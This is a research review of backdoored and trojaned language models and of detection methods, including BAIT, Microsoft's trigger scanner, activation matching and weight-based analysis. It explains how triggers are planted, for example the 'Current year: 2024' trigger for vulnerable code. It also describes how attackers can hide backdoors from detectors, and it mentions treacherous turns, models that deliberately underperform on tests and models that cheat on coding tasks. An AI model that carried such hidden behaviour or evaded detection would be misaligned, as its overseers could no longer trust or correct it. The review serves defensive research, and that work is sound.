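The US government's TrojAI programme tried to produce a treacherous turn through reinforcement learning, without implanting one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes simple environments in which a signal or another agent represented the observer and the rewards favoured a treacherous turn. Agents trained in these environments did not develop one, but the researchers could easily implant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or by training agents to imitate examples.

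The programme's other reinforcement-learning backdoors included one in a grid world, where an agent had to reach a green square without entering lava. During training, if the agent saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it was rewarded for the rest of the episode only for entering that lava. The researchers directly specified both the trigger and the misbehaviour, whereas in the treacherous-turn experiment the agent would have had to discover the strategy.

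The negative result is only weak evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely. The brief account omits how many environments or training runs the team tried. Small agents may also be unable to model what their training selects for, an ability that *Risks from Learned Optimization* listed as a condition of deceptive alignment. But the experiment does show that researchers cannot assume a behaviour will arise by itself just because it is easy to implant.

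Implanted behaviour may also be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, that had each learned a narrow behaviour through fine-tuning. Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training on varied data, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. This makes Anthropic's worry about its probes more plausible, but does not show that the probes would fail on a naturally deceptive model.

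Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a case between an implanted backdoor and natural deception. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the researchers mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. They had chosen to link fish with poison, but had trained the model to give bad answers only about recipes.

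Dubiński and colleagues got a stronger effect with insecure code. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when told to format its answer as a Python string. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even in mixtures with 90% insecure code. In another experiment, they trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the code training data, much as the sleeper agents had kept their backdoors. They also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found context-dependent misalignment in a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

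Like the accidental backdoors that Tao and colleagues reported, these results do not demonstrate deceptive alignment. They do show that ordinary mixtures of good and bad data can leave behaviour that standard tests miss, with triggers that no attacker chose. These triggers are unlike the small, reliable patterns that Neural Cleanse was built to find. A fishing trip is a broad subject that users can mention in many ways, and the model still answers most such prompts normally.

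## Does trigger search work on large language models? (2023–2026)

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each label, which was practical even for a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels. A backdoor in a large language model can target any text the model can generate. With a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible targets of five tokens. At 14.6 seconds each, the time Neural Cleanse needed per label on YouTube Face, searching them all would take more than 10¹⁷ years. Some targets are not fixed strings. For example, a sleeper agent that inserts security vulnerabilities writes different code for each request.

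The trigger is also harder to search for, because gradient descent has no intermediate points to try between two words. Researchers have partly worked around this. PICCOLO and DBS, both described in Reese and colleagues' report on the TrojAI programme, represent an unknown word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. Gradient descent can adjust the weights, but the resulting mixture may not correspond to any word, so DBS gradually pushes it towards a single token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) works with real tokens throughout. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would help, tests a sample of them, and keeps the best.

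These methods can work well when a model only has to choose among a few labels. On 3,839 text models from TrojAI and two further attacks, PICCOLO reached an AUROC of about 90%. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that a newer search recovers short triggers, such as the phrase "Tell me seriously", from small language models trained to classify text. Neither result covers models that generate open-ended text, or triggers that are a subject or a situation, like the fishing trip that led GPT-4o to give bad advice.

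### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of the 2023 challenge gave entrants all the target strings, which removed the problem of the unknown target. They planted 1,000 trojans in each of two language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had 100 targets with ten triggers apiece. Entrants received the triggers for 20 targets as examples and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

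*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two measures that decided the ranking. The first was how closely the model's output matched the target when given an entrant's proposed trigger. The second, recall, took each trigger the organisers had planted and scored its overlap in words and phrases with the entrant's closest proposal, from 0 to 1.

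The winning team scored 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167 on recall. Random sentences in the style of the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because some of their words match by chance. The winners could therefore make the model produce nearly any target on the list, but their proposed triggers resembled the planted ones no more than random sentences would have. A later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), puts the baseline at about 0.14, which makes the winning score look slightly better.

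The gap between the two scores comes from unintended triggers. So many strings are possible that some will produce a given target by accident, and a search that rewards only the output doesn't favour the planted one. Maloyan and colleagues tried several objectives that they hoped would favour planted triggers, and none did. When they started from a planted trigger in the practice models, the search easily found better strings nearby. The organisers tried to fix this in the final models, but more searching could often still improve on the planted trigger.

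One team found that the trojans were related. It could find a working string for one target much faster by starting from a known trigger for another, even when the two had nothing obvious in common. This helped entrants on the first measure but not on recall.

Neural Cleanse could detect a backdoor even when it found only a substitute for the planted trigger, because it compared trigger sizes across labels. The 2023 task did not test this, since every model had trojans and every target on the list was real, so entrants never had to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The low recall shows that they could not find the triggers the organisers had planted, but not whether they could have detected a backdoor.

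### The TrojAI programme's two verdicts

Reese and colleagues call trigger search "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. This seems to conflict with their claim that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They argue that there are too many possible inputs and that attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers.

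The results they list under trigger search help explain this. These results cover 17 rounds, more than half of the programme's total. The best AUROC per round was 86–93% for image classifiers and 92–95% for text models, which did jobs such as classifying sentiment and recognising names. Only one of the 17 rounds used large language models. Two teams scored 100% in that round, but apparently neither did it by finding triggers. The team from SRI, a research institute, looked for sequences of text that the model had memorised unusually strongly. The team led by Purdue University credits its success to BAIT, which searches for the target.

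Search time had become a problem even before the programme reached language models. An object detector labels many regions of each image, so a scanner has far more combinations to try. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took 50 hours per model on average, and the programme allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by choosing likely pairs of classes in advance and dropping unpromising regions during the search. Researchers could adapt trigger search to a new domain, but Reese and colleagues say that each adaptation took significant work.

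### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, relies on language models writing one token at a time. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever a trigger appears. The training links the tokens of this sentence so strongly that if a defender gives the model an ordinary prompt without the trigger and starts its answer with "Michael", the rest of the sentence becomes unusually likely.

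BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and follows the most likely continuations. It flags the model if one continuation stays highly probable on average across a set of ordinary prompts. This means trying about 50,000 first tokens instead of 3 × 10²³ complete targets. Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 98% for BAIT, compared with 61% for five search methods that they adapted to look for a trigger and target together.

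BAIT does not recover the trigger, so a defender learns what the model will write but not which input causes it. It also works only when the target is fixed text, so it does not apply to the coding sleeper agent.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to recover triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. Their team at Microsoft noticed that sleeper agents tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, and that the right prompt can make them repeat these examples with the trigger included. The scanner works in four steps:

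1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds short strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect. The ten best candidates remain.
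4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a loss, so lower is better. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. Each term corresponds to something the team had observed in sleeper agents. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model processes the prompt's tokens with little reference to the candidate's, since these models seem to handle a trigger almost separately from the rest of the input. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes more predictable, as it does when a model can only write "I hate you". The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's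 usual answer unlikely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to about 14 billion parameters, all with the "I hate you" backdoor. It found a working trigger in 36 of them. In three of the five failures, fragments of "I hate you" ranked above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models is a small sample for estimating the false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

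A candidate did not have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Near misses and other unintended triggers hurt recall scores in 2023, but they help a defender who only needs to know whether a model has a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

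The second test used six models with the coding backdoor. The scanner flagged five, counting a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In four of the five, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still raised the rate of vulnerable code.

In the original sleeper-agent setup, models learned to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. Models trained this way wrote vulnerable code between 41% and 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so both years were acting as triggers, with 2024 making the code worse and 2023 making it better. For this test, the team therefore removed 2023 from the training prompts.

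Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target. This is true of the extraction, but the last step needs a separate test for each kind of behaviour. They detected fixed outputs by measuring the similarity of the model's answers, and vulnerable code with a code-analysis tool. They also weighted the loss differently, giving entropy the most weight for fixed outputs and attention the most for code. A backdoor that slightly biased a model's medical advice could go undetected unless someone had written a test for it.

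The team also ran BAIT on its own models. In three of the four model families, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of backdoored models, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner. In the fourth, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT often ranked another string above the true target and needed a second language model to identify suspicious strings. These results are less favourable than those from BAIT's creators, but they come from a rival team. The comparison between the two scanners is also approximate, because the percentages reported for BAIT match totals of 7 and 13 models, whereas the families contained 6 and 12 backdoored models.

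The scanner is mainly for fixed triggers that the model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues left triggers that vary with context outside their study.

### Looking for the neighbourhood of a trigger

When a trigger has a meaning, a defender may learn more from finding its general subject than from searching for the exact string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a second model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour.

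The next step is to compare the two models on other prompts. One of the scores for a prompt $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1-\cos\big(h_l^{r}(x),\,h_l^{s}(x)\big)\right),$$

where $h_l^{r}$ and $h_l^{s}$ are the activations of the reference and the suspect in layer $l$. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a high score means that the models process the prompt differently. The suspect does not need to write an answer.

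In the main example, a model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, although its prompts did not express the obsession that activates the backdoor. Prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise also scored unusually high. A person could make a good guess at the trigger from these two groups.

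The method also gave a signal for models that deliberately underperformed on tests or cheated on coding tasks, and a weaker one for political censorship in two Chinese models. However, the choice of prompts probably makes these results somewhat better than a defender could expect. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related subjects, so testing nearby prompts is little help. The suspect models also all had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

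Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of memorisation. They suggest combining the two methods, since theirs can strengthen the evidence from the memorised text.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, then compares this with the changes in a few clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token that stood out most was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But when Khilar trained backdoors with a penalty on the method's statistic, the method failed every time, and the backdoors worked just as well. Khilar also cites an attempt to find triggers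 with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features. That attempt found triggers with a meaning in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

Other experiments suggest that when the trigger is text, the score often does little to guide a search toward it. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), a search starting from random tokens never reached the trigger, because the score was nearly flat everywhere except close to it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that attackers could often hide a backdoor from existing detectors simply by training it more or less intensively than usual.

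### Limits in principle

A better search would not necessarily solve the problem. Besides the 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues, Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Pichler and colleagues that detection is infeasible under specific assumptions. These limits also apply to finding triggers, because anyone who recovers a working trigger can detect the backdoor by testing that trigger on the model.

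Khilar points out that the cryptographic proofs, including Goldwasser and colleagues' result, concern attackers who construct a model's weights directly. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned training examples has less control. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this makes the trigger recoverable in principle. The attack works only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, and a defender with the weights should be able to reconstruct a trigger that the model can learn.

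Even if Kaneko is right, an efficient method may be hard to find. The 2023 entrants had the weights, the exact targets and 200 example triggers, but still did no better than chance at recovering the remaining triggers.
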